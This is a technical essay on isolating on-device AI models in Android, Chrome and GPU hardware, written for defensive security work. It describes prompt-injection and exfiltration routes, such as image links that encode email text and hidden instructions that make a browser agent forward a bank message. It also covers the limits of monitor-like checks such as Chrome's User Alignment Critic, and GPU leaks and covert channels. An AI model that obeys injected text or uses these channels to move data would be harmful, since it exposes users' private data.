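Restricted package binding closes most of those ways. Android keeps a list of the packages that a protected package may exchange messages with, and blocks all other connections in both directions. For Android System Intelligence, the list covers Bluetooth, contacts, media, telephony, the system's user interface and one companion package. AICore has its own list, which only a full system update can change, according to Google's developer documentation.

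The protected packages also lack Android's internet permission. They have to go through the companion package, Private Compute Services, whose source code Google publishes. It offers three narrow functions instead of a general connection:

- It downloads models from a list fixed in advance, the same for all users.
- It looks up items in an online database, using encryption that hides from the server which item the phone fetched.
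- It takes part in *federated learning*, in which each phone computes on its own data and the server sees only the combined result from many phones.

The features can be closed source, but outsiders can still inspect the code that connects to the network to learn what kinds of data a phone could send.

Smart Reply suggestions appear inside the keyboard, but the Private Compute Core draws them, so the keyboard app cannot read them. The keyboard can still detect how many suggestions are showing. If the list shrank with every letter typed, a malicious keyboard could infer their text from the count. Android therefore stops filtering the suggestions after a series of keystrokes. A suggestion's text leaves the Private Compute Core only when the user taps it.

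AICore serves many apps with one model, so it also needs to protect those apps from one another. Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, say that AICore handles requests independently, one app at a time, and keeps no record of the input or output. This addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's concern about shared mechanisms, as long as AICore's code works as intended. Zhang and Couque do not explain how AICore clears its memory between apps, and an attacker who controlled the engine could skip that step. Some features in the Private Compute Core run in isolated processes that the system regularly replaces, which limits how long anything can stay in memory. Google's AICore documentation does not mention such restarts.

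AICore also filters prompts and outputs for unsafe content. These filters are designed to catch harmful text, so they would not flag a bank balance or a private message.

### Whether AICore uses the isolated-process framework

Google's descriptions of AICore mention neither isolatedProcess nor OnDeviceIntelligence, but the source history suggests a connection. *Addressing API feedback* (Bandaru, 2024), a change to the OnDeviceIntelligence framework, cites an internal Google document with the short name "isolated-aicore" as its context, as does the earlier change that added the system service. A July 2025 commit, *Clean up @FlaggedApi(FLAG_ENABLE_ON_DEVICE_INTELLIGENCE)* (Bandaru, 2025), records that the OnDeviceIntelligence feature has launched. Google's engineers probably had AICore in mind when they built the framework.

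That doesn't prove that AICore on people's phones uses OnDeviceIntelligence. AICore runs on Android 14, while the AOSP chapter dates OnDeviceIntelligence to Android 15, so AICore can't use the framework on every phone it supports. It could use the framework on newer phones, or set the isolatedProcess flag without it. Anyone could check a given phone for the flag in AICore's manifest. Until Google documents the answer, this section's claims about OnDeviceIntelligence may not apply to Gemini Nano.

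### What a compromised engine can still do

The AOSP chapter says that a compromised inference engine cannot exfiltrate the model's weights or the user's data. This is true of an engine acting alone, because it has no network connection. But the engine sends its answers to programs that may well have one, so data could leave the device through those answers.

The simplest way for an attacker who controls the engine to leak data is through its reply. When asked to summarise an email, the engine can return a summary with an image link whose web address encodes part of the email. If the mail app displays formatted text and loads images automatically, it will request that address and send the data to the attacker's server. As with the forwarded bank message, the request breaks no rule that the kernel enforces. Displaying the summary as plain text would prevent this leak, and Chromium's developers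 have a similar general rule that programs should treat model output as untrusted data.

A compromised engine can also leak data between apps by keeping what one app sends and putting it into a later reply to another. This is the first leak on Lampson's list. OnDeviceIntelligence runs once for the whole phone, rather than separately for each user, because large models take up so much memory. Starting a fresh process for each app would stop the leak but would require loading the model again.

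The weights may be easier to leak than the chapter suggests. In OmniROM's copy of the code, the check on replies allows file descriptors that are read-only. The engine already holds read-only descriptors for the weights, so it could send one to the app in a reply. Another of Android's access rules might still stop the app from reading the file.

A compromised engine can also attack the programs that read its replies. Checking a Bundle means unpacking it, and for ordinary replies system_server does the unpacking. The check protects the app, but it also brings hostile data into one of the most privileged processes on the phone. A bug fix in e Foundation's copy of the source shows the risk of mistakes there. It describes a crash that occurred because a new line of code caused a Bundle to be unpacked. That bug affected configuration updates from the storage service, but replies also arrive in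 Bundles. An engine can also fail to reply. *Added new error handling logic and executors for remote calls* (Bandaru, 2025) changed the framework to avoid several crashes and to handle callbacks that never arrive.

The most unusual channel is the *data-augmentation callback*, which lets the inference process request more data from the calling app partway through a request, so that a model can look up relevant documents. The default implementation returns an empty Bundle, so an app shares no data through it unless its developers write the lookup themselves. If they do, a compromised engine can request anything the lookup will find. For example, if the mail app responds by searching the whole mailbox, an engine with no rights of its own can read all of it. The framework checks the form of the request and the response, but only the app can decide whether summarizing one email justifies fetching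 a message from the bank. A hidden instruction in the email could lead to the same request even with the engine working normally, provided the model's output determines what to look up.

Lampson's point about the bill also applies to Android. The framework records the timing of each inference so that the phone can attribute the battery use to the app that requested the inference. An engine that controlled those timings could encode a little data in them, which any program with permission to read the records could then extract. Few programs have that permission, so this channel is a minor concern compared with the reply.

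Even so, an attacker who compromises the engine gets no access to a shell, files or the network, all of which a compromised OpenClaw would provide. This is an improvement, but app developers still have to do more to prevent exfiltration than the phrase "cannot exfiltrate" implies.

### What the boundary costs in time

Every message between processes takes time, and streaming requires many messages. A model generates text in *tokens*, pieces of a few characters each, and the framework can deliver each token separately. If replies go through system_server, each token requires two Binder messages, one from the engine to system_server and one from system_server to the app.

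Neither the AOSP chapter nor Zhang and Couque give a measured time for a Binder message or for a token, so their accounts do not allow a direct comparison. Assuming a model produces 20 tokens a second, each token takes 50 milliseconds. The two messages would add 1% to that time if each took a quarter of a millisecond, and would halve the speed if each took 25 milliseconds.

The design also keeps bulky data out of the messages. The engine reads the weights from a file through a descriptor, and an app can pass a large input through shared memory. Developers can measure the remaining overhead on their own phones, since an app can request timing and throughput figures with a reply from the framework. Memory would probably be the larger overhead if Android ran a second inference process to separate apps more strictly.

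### What Apple, Google and Microsoft document

The uncertainty about AICore is typical of the industry. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) examined how much the public documentation of four systems establishes about their handling of private data. They did not test any devices. Both work for Google, but the study used no confidential information and does not represent the company's views.

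The four systems are of different kinds. The first, Apple's Foundation Models framework, gives apps a text model on the device, and the study covers the version Apple presented in 2025. The second, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, runs requests on Apple's servers and is unrelated to Android's Private Compute Core, despite the similar name. The third is AICore's request API. The fourth, Microsoft's Recall, takes snapshots of a Windows user's screen and builds a searchable index of them.

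For each system, Chung and Badhe first fixed a *feature boundary*, a record of which data sources, tools, stored data and network routes belong to the feature being assessed. They then scored the feature from 0 to 3 in five areas. A 0 requires positive evidence that a control is missing or that the facts contradict it. A broad policy or general setting earns a 1, and a documented control specific to the feature can earn a 2. A 3 requires evidence that the control works, including tests of attempts to bypass it and repeat tests after updates. If a question applies but the answer isn't in the documents, the score is "undetermined".

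| System | Limits on data used | Separation of contexts | Memory and retention | Tools and fallback | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android AICore | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

The 1s in the first two columns mean that the documents describe a coarse boundary, such as one around a request or a user account, but do not show that a system uses only the data a particular task needs. AICore's scores in both columns are based on the isolation of requests and of the apps that send them.

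Recall and AICore both score 2 for retention, AICore because Google specifies that it does not keep requests, and Recall because Microsoft documents what it stores and for how long. A user worried about someone searching through old screenshots would still see a large difference between them, so the scores do not rank the products by privacy.

The fourth column covers *workflow mediation*, the checks and notices that apply when a model's work leads to a tool call or sends data to another computer. To score 1, a system needs user or administrator confirmation, or a notice that actually reaches them, for the action or route in question. Under Chung and Badhe's rules, one unanswered question makes the whole score undetermined if the answer could change the result. Each system had such a question:

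- In Foundation Models, the app supplies the tools but Apple's framework dispatches the calls to them, and the documents leave open what notice the framework owes at that point.
- For Private Cloud Compute, the open question is the notice about where a request goes.
- AICore has unresolved notice duties of its own, separate from those of the apps that call it.
- Recall sends some requests for information about web pages, and the documents do not settle what notice the user gets.

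These systems may do better than the table shows, because a control can exist even when evidence of it is missing. Chung and Badhe ask each company for a specification that states what event triggers a notice, who receives the notice and when, where the data goes, and what kind of data it is. Such a specification could raise the score, but showing that the notices arrive would require a record from a running system.

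Chung and Badhe checked their scoring only lightly. One of them, who had designed the scoring, and a colleague at Google scored the four systems separately and agreed on 19 of 20 items. Three of the five columns, covering 12 of the items, had the same value for every system, so Chung and Badhe draw no conclusion about reliability. The two scorers disagreed only on AICore's accountability, which the author scored 1 and the colleague considered undetermined. The final table uses the colleague's more cautious answer, so at least on that item the scoring did not favour Google, the authors' employer.

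Chung and Badhe also rule out making a system look safer than it is by assessing only the model's API and leaving out the app that acts on the reply. Under their rules, a score for the API does not apply to the complete task. If the mail app can send messages, an assessment of "summarise this and reply" must include the send function, the choice of recipient and whatever the app stores. The result stays undetermined until someone has examined all of them.

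## Chromium's rule that model output is untrusted data

Web browsers had to handle hostile input long before they contained language models. Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge, splits the browser into processes, much as an operating system runs programs in separate processes. *Renderer* processes interpret web pages and run their scripts. According to Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing*, renderers are likely to be compromised, so they run with few rights and ask the *browser process* for other resources over IPC. The browser process has all the rights of the user's account and decides which requests to grant.

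The main goals of Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* are to stop attackers from running their own code and to stop users' information from passing between origins. An *origin* is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. The *same-origin policy* stops a page from one origin reading another origin's data, but a model that reads several sites could carry data between them. Hiding the model's weights from the user is not a goal, because the file is on the user's computer.

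### The rule of 2

Chromium's developers already had a rule for code that handles data from the internet, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a piece of code may combine at most two of the following:

- **Untrustworthy input**, which comes from an unverified source or has a format complicated enough for a parser to mishandle.
- **An unsafe language**, such as C or C++, in which a mistake can let a program overwrite memory it should not touch.
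- **High privilege**, a relative term that covers the browser process because it can do anything the user can.

The rule targets memory errors. Chromium cites a Microsoft engineer's estimate that these errors account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixes each year. Of 130 critical Chromium bugs public in March 2019, all but about five were obviously due to memory corruption.

An inference engine in C++ that summarises web pages already has the first two properties, so it must not have the third. Developers could rewrite the engine in a safe language such as Rust, but that would be a large job. They could accept input only from verified sources, but then the engine couldn't summarise most of the web. The remaining option is to run the engine in a *sandbox*, a process from which the operating system has removed most rights.

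The model file is also a complicated input. Chromium trusts it as much as its own code if Chrome's updater can verify where it came from. WebNN, an experimental interface, lets websites run their own models in the browser. Those models lack that verification, so WebNN needs a trusted process to control which operations they can reach.

Chromium makes an exception for models that only split text into tokens and compute on them, because it does not count those steps as complex processing. The rule of 2 suggests one reason is that inference is mostly arithmetic that runs the same way whatever the numbers are. Code that branches on the values it reads is riskier, because an attacker can use those values to control what it does. The exception does not cover images, audio or video, which need complicated decoders.

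The rule offers little protection against prompt injection. IronClaw satisfies it because it is written in Rust, yet several of Pirch and colleagues' attacks on IronClaw succeeded. Willison compares the rule to his "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Both warn against combining three things, but changing the programming language removes none of Willison's three.

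### Control of any input means control of all output

Chromium's separate rule for injection is that developers must assume that an attacker who can control any input to a model can control all of its output.

This rule is a design assumption, not a measurement. An attacker who hides a sentence in a web page will often fail to get the output he wants. But when the model runs on users' own computers, he can usually get a copy and privately test thousands of wordings before publishing the page. A program that is safe only when the attack fails therefore gives its users little assurance.

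A model therefore cannot sanitise data. Suppose the mail app's developers first pass each email through a model that deletes anything resembling a command, then give the cleaned text to the summariser. The hidden line is part of the cleaning model's input, so under Chromium's rule the cleaned text is as untrustworthy as the original. The extra step may catch many attacks, but it does not justify giving the summariser's output any more authority.

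Chromium's rule covers the format of model output as well as its meaning. A program that expects a short list from the model may receive a malformed one, built to trigger a bug in the code that reads it.

### Two ways to consume the output

Chromium allows developers to parse a model's output in a sandboxed process or to restrict that output to *safe types*, such as an array of floating-point numbers.

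Chromium already handles images by the first method. PNG is a complicated format, and its C decoder has had memory errors. Chromium therefore recommends decoding a PNG in a sandboxed process, which converts it to a plain grid of pixels and sends that grid to the privileged process. A malicious image may still take over the decoder, but the privileged process reads only the pixel grid. With a model's answer, the sandboxed process would likewise parse the text and send only the few values the feature needs.

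The values travel through *Mojo*, Chromium's IPC system. Developers declare each message and the type of every field in an interface file, and Chromium generates the code that packs and unpacks the messages. These declared types make Mojo a narrower interface than Android's Bundle. The unpacking code is in C++ and runs with high privilege. Chromium accepts this exception for speed, and partly because the code is well suited to *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds it huge numbers of malformed messages to find crashes.

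Safe types need no separate parsing step. They include simple numbers, web addresses, times, file paths and one plain bitmap format. The rule of 2 also permits privileged code to read JSON, a common text format for structured data, because Chromium now parses it in Rust instead of C++.

"Safe" refers only to the unpacking. Chromium gives the example of a file path containing "../", which means the parent folder. The browser can read the path without a memory error and then open a file outside the intended folder. Chromium also warns that text that matches a pattern can still be harmful.

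### From two bits to an open-ended string

Safe types keep an attacker from corrupting memory. The attacker's influence on what happens next depends on how many different outputs the receiving program accepts. Choosing one of *N* accepted outputs conveys log₂ *N* bits.

One model might sort email into personal, work, newsletter and junk, while another writes a 100-token reply. If the second model has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, each token conveys up to 15 bits.

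| What the receiving program accepts | Possible outputs | Most an attacker can express |
|---|---|---|
| A score, used only to decide whether it is above a threshold | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of four labels | 4 | 2 bits |
| One 32-bit float, used in full | up to 2³² | 32 bits |
| 100 tokens of text | up to 2¹⁵⁰⁰ | 1,500 bits |

With four labels, the developers can write down what the mail app will do in each case and decide whether that is acceptable, which nobody can do for 2¹⁵⁰⁰ replies. In terms of effective authority, the labels leave at most four courses of action in the second set, however the attacker words his email. The table also shows that a safe type can carry a lot of data. An array of a thousand floats holds 32,000 bits, enough for several pages of someone's mail.

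JSON can fall anywhere in this range. Suppose the model returns an object with two fields, an action and a recipient, and the browser process parses it with the Rust parser. If the action is "forward" and the recipient is the attacker's address, the object parses correctly, but the app is about to leak the mailbox. The developers could replace the address with a position in the user's list of 200 contacts. That cuts the field to under eight bits and rules out a stranger's address, but the model could still choose the wrong contact.

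Even one bit of output can be harmful if it decides whether a payment goes ahead. With the four labels, an attacker can get a fraudulent invoice filed under "work". If the app deletes junk automatically, a compromised engine can also delete any message it classifies by labeling it junk. Each label carries two bits, so an engine that labels a thousand emails could pass 2,000 bits to anyone able to read the labels.

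A real example near the narrow end of the table is Chrome's model for predicting whether a user will accept a site's request to send notifications. *Looking Inside Chromium’s On-Device AI Stack* (2026), by Island, a company that sells a Chromium-based browser to businesses, describes this 31-kilobyte model. Its inputs are numbers the browser has counted itself, such as how often the user refused similar requests in the last 28 days, and its output is one probability. If acceptance looks very unlikely, Chrome shows a quieter indicator instead of the usual prompt. A wrong answer leads to the wrong kind of prompt, but the user still decides whether to allow the notifications.

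Features that write summaries or letters can't restrict the model's output so narrowly, because the user wants the text itself. For these features, Chromium recommends limiting the text's length, clearly marking it as model output, and letting users review anything written on their behalf before it goes to a third party.

### The process that runs Chrome's model

Chrome uses Gemini Nano for features such as the Summarizer API, which lets a web page request a summary. According to Island, the model runs in a separate process that Chrome's task manager lists as "On-Device Model Service". The engine, ChromeML, is not part of the open-source code. Island reports that it has crashed many times and the browser recovers by starting a new process.

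The sandbox is looser than the one Chromium prefers for pure computation, because large models need the graphics chip. Chromium's list of sandbox types describes this sandbox as equivalent to that of the GPU process, which handles graphics for the whole browser. The same file notes that the GPU process talks to drivers that "may not be expecting untrusted input". An attacker who takes over the engine can therefore try to exploit a graphics driver.

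Permissions for the model's process differ by platform. On a Mac, Chromium's *on_device_model_execution.sb* (2023) sets them. The Chromium 139 version lets the process connect to the graphics drivers, read some system preferences, and read and write files in the user's cache and temporary folders. An Android isolated process gets fewer permissions. Island describes the model's process as having no network access and limited access to files.

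Before the sandbox restrictions begin, Chromium's start-up code for the model process loads the engine and, on most desktop systems, briefly opens each graphics device so that the drivers are in memory. The process has not received any text from a web page at that point, so an attacker's page can't exploit the extra access.

Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform* lists the model process as unsandboxed on Android and on Linux other than ChromeOS. Chromium last updated that table for version 128, from 2024, and the start-up code includes sandbox settings for Linux, so the entry may be out of date. If it is still correct, the engine on those systems has all three properties that the rule of 2 forbids in combination, unless the exception for plain text applies. On Android, Chromium also has code that passes requests to the phone's own model APIs. For those requests, Android's isolation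 matters more than Chrome's.

### How a request reaches the model

Three layers of Mojo interfaces connect a feature to the model. At the bottom, OnDeviceModelService loads a model. In Chromium's 2023 version, this interface accepted calls only from the browser process, which opened the model's files and passed them in, much as Android passes file descriptors. The browser process passed most files as read-only but not the weights, and a code comment marked this for correction. Once loaded, the model provides *sessions*, each with its own context. In Chromium's newer code, a caller adds text to a session with Append and requests an answer with Generate.

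A broker sits above these. Chromium's 2025 broker interface lists 18 capabilities a program can request, including summarising, detecting scams and submitting a password change. Any process may make a request, and the browser process answers it. The browser sets up a session that connects to the model process, so prompts and replies can then bypass the browser process. That keeps hostile text away from the most privileged part of the browser, but the browser then controls access to the model rather than individual messages, so the caller has to do the checking.

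A reply can contain both of the output types in Chromium's guidelines. In Chromium's 2023 definition, each piece of a reply has a string and, optionally, an array of floats that rate the safety of the text so far. A comment says these scores range from 0 to 1, but the declared type allows any float, including NaN ("not a number"). Every greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program that blocks text only if its score is greater than 0.9 would let the text through. The receiver therefore has to check the range itself. The scores also come from the same process as the text, so an attacker who controls that process can write both harmful text and a score that rates it as safe.

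Chromium's settings for individual features can cap the number of output tokens and specify a *response constraint*, which restricts the form of the answer as the model generates it. Prompt injection can't make the model produce text outside the permitted form. But an attacker who has taken over the engine can bypass these limits, so the receiving program has to check the form and length again.

Separate sessions also keep one caller's text out of another's context, though Chromium expects a shared model to leak some information about earlier inputs through side channels.

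### Where Chrome's agent may read and act

Chrome's own agent clicks and types on web pages for the user, so it must do more than return a number. Its planner, Gemini, reads pages and chooses each action. The agent works in a browser where the user is already logged in to her bank and email. An attacker who took control of it through indirect prompt injection in a page could use it to carry data between sites that the same-origin policy keeps apart.

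Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, announced *agent origin sets* as a limit on this. For each task, a gating function decides which of the origins proposed by the planner are relevant, and Chrome keeps two sets. The agent can only read from *read-only* origins, but it can also click and type on *read-writable* ones. If a user wants a recipe's ingredients added to a shopping basket, the recipe site belongs in the read-only set and the shop in the read-writable set. The user's bank is in neither, so a hostile comment under the recipe cannot send the agent there. Chrome doesn't show the model content from origins outside these sets, including advertisements embedded in a permitted page.

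A separate Gemini model, the *User Alignment Critic*, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. A variant of the critic also vets any new origin before the agent goes there. A web address made up by the model could contain private data, so a fixed check limits the agent to known public addresses. This check would stop a leak like the one in which an image link in a summary contained a hidden part of an email.

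At launch, Chrome implemented only part of this design. Parker explains that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so that Google could see how the limits affected real tasks. A single set cannot mark a site as readable but not writable. Chrome must either add the recipe site to the set, which also lets the agent post there, or leave reading unrestricted.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that in the least restrictive of them, a successful prompt injection could bypass the policy and steal data from other sites. This finding supports the case for something like origin sets, but it is not evidence that anyone has defeated them. The study's project page contains advice to be cautious with all such agents, with specific mention of Anthropic's Claude for Chrome but not Google's agent.

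The critic is hard to reconcile with Chromium's rule about model output. The planner reads hostile pages, so developers must assume that an attacker controls what it proposes. The critic's input describes that proposal, so the rule requires developers to distrust the critic's verdict too. Parker calls the critic a trusted component and argues that web content can't poison it directly, but an attacker could still influence it through the planner. An attacker could do little with a description that contains only an origin and the word "click", but much more with one that includes the full text of a message. Chrome can enforce the finished sets with ordinary code, but a model helps decide what goes into them, so the arrangement falls short of Anderson's reference monitor.

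Origin sets also can't separate content within a single origin. Suppose a user asks the agent to answer her webmail, and a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to forward a message from her bank. Both emails and the "Send" button belong to the same origin, which has to be read-writable for the task, so origin sets can't stop the agent from forwarding the bank's message.

For that case Chrome relies on other layers. A classifier checks every page the agent reads for prompt injection. The agent is also supposed to ask the user's permission before it sends a message or makes a purchase, but Parker writes only that it "will try to" pause. That is a weaker guarantee than the one for a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, where Chrome always asks for confirmation. Google tests these defences with automated attacks and offers up to $20,000 for reports of serious breaches of the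 boundaries, but Parker gives no figures for how often the attacks succeed.

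## LeftoverLocals: leaks through a shared graphics processor

Chrome's model process and Android's isolated process have few rights, but a large model also needs a graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip built for the arithmetic in neural networks. Other programs use the same chips. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, one process could read data that another had left behind and reconstruct a language model's replies from it. Vendors have since released fixes for the flaw, CVE-2023-4969, but some devices may still leak.

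Running the model without these chips is rarely practical. To produce each token, a typical model multiplies the numbers that represent the text by nearly all of its weights. A GPU or NPU does many of these multiplications at once. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for protecting models on phones, cites work in which an NPU made language models up to 7.3 times faster. With that speedup, a model that writes 20 tokens a second with the NPU would write fewer than three without it.

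### What one GPU program left for the next

A GPU contains many *compute units*. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84, and one of Qualcomm's phone GPUs has 8. Each unit has a small, fast area called *local memory*, typically 16 to 64 kilobytes, where a GPU program keeps values it needs repeatedly. The Radeon's local memory totals about 5.5 megabytes.

GPUs usually run one program to completion before starting the next, even if the two come from different processes. A neural network may launch a separate GPU program for each layer, so processes can take turns very often. On the affected chips, nothing reliably cleared local memory between turns, so the next program could read data the previous one had left there.

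The kernel controls which parts of main memory a process can reach, but local memory is inside the GPU, where the kernel did not check access. In Anderson's terms, the reference monitor was not always invoked. An attacker only needed to run computations on the GPU, which ordinary apps can usually do. CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, describes leaks between applications, processes and users. Docker containers did not prevent the leaks.

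### Reconstructing a model's reply

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) gives the fullest account of the leak. In the test, one process ran a chat with an open 7-billion-parameter model on a Radeon graphics processor, while another repeatedly read whatever data remained in the processor's local memory. This leaked about 181 megabytes per query.

Almost all of that was intermediate arithmetic. The attacker used leaked weights to identify the model, then downloaded a full copy from the internet. The model's last layer computes each new token from a list of numbers about 4 kilobytes long. The list fitted in local memory, so the attacker could capture all of it and repeat the calculation with the downloaded weights. Keeping the weights secret would have made this step harder, but Chrome stores its model on the user's disk.

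Trail of Bits describes the recovered text as highly faithful but gives no percentage. Some words were missing, duplicated or wrong. One wrong word was "Facebook", in a reply that also contained names such as Google and Amazon. The researchers also made the attack easier by replacing the chat program's routine for the last layer with one that kept the whole list in local memory. They believed a more complicated attack would work without this change, but did not demonstrate one.

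Phones were harder to attack. The researchers could not keep a listening app running on the GPU in the background while someone used another app. The leak worked only if the two apps were side by side or the listening app switched quickly to the foreground.

### Who was affected, and what they fixed

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and gave the companies 125 days to respond before publishing on 16 January 2024.

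| Vendor | Affected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Fixes in the A17 and M3 processors; the M2 MacBook Air still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Yes | A firmware update for some devices |
| AMD | Yes | An optional protected mode, from May 2024 |
| Imagination | Some chips, according to Google | A driver update in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | No, according to both companies | None needed |
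| Intel | Not in the tests | No reply |

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, explains that the optional mode stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. AMD expects the mode to slow down machines where several processes would otherwise use the GPU at once. An administrator has to turn it on, so a machine with an AMD GPU may still have the leak even with every update installed.

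Local memory also has to be cleared before another process's program can read it. Mesa, a set of open-source graphics drivers, already wiped local memory on AMD chips, but with a separate GPU program that ran after the original one. Another process's program could run between the two and read the data. WebGPU, which gives web pages access to the GPU, avoids the leak by initialising local memory before a page can read it, though this reduces speed.

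### The driver as an attack surface

A process uses the GPU through a *driver*, the software that controls the device. On Linux and Android, part of the driver runs inside the kernel, and programs send it numbered commands called *ioctls*. This part interprets the commands' arguments, manages memory and sets up work for the GPU. It runs with the kernel's rights and is usually written in C. If an attacker controls the inference engine, the driver has all three properties that Chromium's rule of 2 forbids combining.

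Some designs put another process between the engine and the accelerator. A diagram in the AOSP chapter shows Android's accelerators behind a separate driver process, which an isolated engine would have to reach by IPC. That process can filter requests, but attackers can also target it.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-45202* (2026) describes a driver flaw published in August 2026. A program with no special privileges could make GPU system calls that left the driver without a correct record of how it had allocated some memory. The driver might then free the same block twice, which can corrupt kernel memory. The entry's severity score reflects a serious risk to availability but none to confidentiality.

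*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) described a more damaging attack in April 2026. It used *Rowhammer*, a technique in which a program accesses memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an ordinary GPU program changed bits in the tables that control access to GPU memory, which gave it access to all of that memory. The program then exploited memory errors in NVIDIA's driver to gain superuser rights on the computer. According to Semiconductor Engineering (2026), this worked even when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was switched on. The attack relied on GDDR6 memory, which is common on graphics cards but not in phones. On a vulnerable machine, a compromised engine could attempt the same attack if its process is allowed to run arbitrary GPU programs.

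One response is to block access to most of the driver. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) describes work with Arm on the driver for Arm's Mali GPU, which is in billions of Android devices. According to a summary on daily.dev, the reason for this work is that most exploits of Android's kernel drivers since 2021 have targeted the GPU. Google and Arm sorted the driver's commands into those that ordinary apps need, those for measuring performance, and those that apps should never use. The Android Open Source Project's *GPU syscall filtering* explains that Android 16 QPR2 lets phone makers enforce these categories. The filter blocks obsolete commands and those meant only for driver development, and limits performance measurement commands to developers' tools and test apps.

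This is similar to OpenSSH's table of valid requests. A bug in a blocked command can't do harm, even if nobody has found it yet. But the filter has to allow the commands that inference uses, so an attacker can still exploit bugs in those.

### GPU isolation in 2026

Researchers have since found leftover data in other parts of the GPU. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* covers a leak through global memory, the large area that all compute units share. Linux has included a fix since kernel version 6.10. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* covers a related leak through registers, and the fix is again a mode that is off by default.

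Timing leaks are harder to remove because there is no leftover data to clear. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) examines NVIDIA's GH200, a data-centre module that combines a processor and a GPU. Operators can divide its GPU into partitions for different customers. When a GPU program accesses a block of main memory often enough (256 times by default), the driver moves the block into the GPU's own memory. All the partitions share this driver and the counters that record the accesses, so a spy in one partition can time how long its own blocks take to move and infer what is happening in another.

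The spy could tell language models apart with around 90% accuracy and estimate how many tokens a model was processing, with an average error of 4.6. Two cooperating programs could also send about 8,500 bits a second between partitions, with an error rate of 1.5%. NVIDIA does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share the link between processor and GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues respond that their attack does not depend on sharing that link.

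NVIDIA's objection is reasonable for the spy, who learns the length of a prompt but not its contents. It is weaker for the cooperating programs, which use a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. At that speed, a compromised engine with no network access could send an email to a cooperating program in another partition within seconds. Phones have no such partitions, so the measurements do not apply directly to them.

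### XServ: one service in front of the accelerators

Apps would have fewer ways to attack the GPU driver if only one trusted service could open it for AI work. *A System-level Abstraction and Service for Flourishing AI-powered Applications* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a service, XServ, though its main aims are to simplify programming and save resources.

An app sends XServ an input and the name of a capability, such as chat or speech recognition. The service chooses a model that offers the capability, loads it if necessary, and runs the request on a GPU or NPU. The context handler keeps the state that a conversation needs. Apps can also name a particular model, or register their own capabilities with custom processing before and after inference.

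The prototype ran on Linux, on an Intel laptop and a server with an NVIDIA GPU. Adding a capability to an app took between one and five lines of code. The main measurements were:

- When a chat and an image generator shared the GPU, giving the chat priority raised its speed from 5.58 to 8.05 tokens a second.
- Letting the service choose between the GPU and the NPU raised the frame rate for removing a video caller's background from 23.79 to 48.19 frames a second.
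- Three apps that shared one chat model used over 20 gigabytes less disk space, and about 10 gigabytes less memory when running together, than three apps with their own models.

Saving memory is the strongest argument for a shared service on a phone, but central scheduling would help too. Xin, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that running a language model on a phone increased visible stutter in other apps by 153%, while the model slowed by less than 2%. The hardware prioritizes the NPU's memory traffic, a design originally meant for tasks such as recording video. Even an inference process with no permissions can therefore disrupt the app on the screen, and could in principle signal to another program by varying its load.

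The Android Open Source Project's *NPU manager* describes a narrower system service for scheduling. The service decides when apps may load models onto the NPU and adjusts their priority, while the chip maker's driver does the low-level work.

Putting one service in front of the accelerators would give designers a single place to check requests and limit what reaches the driver. If apps could not run their own GPU programs, they could not read leftover data as in LeftoverLocals. But games and video editors need the GPU for other work, so an operating system cannot simply ban those programs.

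The service also becomes a more valuable target, because it handles every app's prompts. Yang and colleagues warn that a unified service lacks the isolation of separate contexts, so a malicious request might reach another request's data. They suggest secure hardware as a remedy but did not build or test it. Custom capabilities add another risk if the service runs apps' code in its own process.

### Leaks between callers of one model

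A bug or a break-in at a shared service can mix up its callers' data even if the GPU works correctly. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a *key-value cache* so it doesn't have to recompute them for the next token. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a known vulnerability to take over vLLM, a widely used program for serving models to many users. They changed the function that looks up each request's part of the cache so that it always returned the first user's part. Two test users then sent greetings with their names, Alice and Bob, and both received a reply addressed to Alice.

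Shi and colleagues compare the GPU programs to confused deputies because they ran unmodified but on the wrong user's data. In their remedy, GIFT, the serving program handles only encrypted text. A separate monitor, 5,600 lines of code running in its own virtual machine, has sole control of the GPU. It holds a key for each user, decrypts the text just before computation, tracks which user owns each region of GPU memory, and blocks operations that would mix users' data. GIFT reduced throughput by at most 5% and did not noticeably delay replies. A version that also protects data from the operating system reduced throughput by up to 10.7%.

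GIFT does not cover timing leaks, and a cache can cause one even if it never returns the wrong data. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, so a service can save time by caching its results for that text. If all callers share this *prompt cache*, a caller whose reply starts unusually soon can tell that someone has recently sent the same opening.

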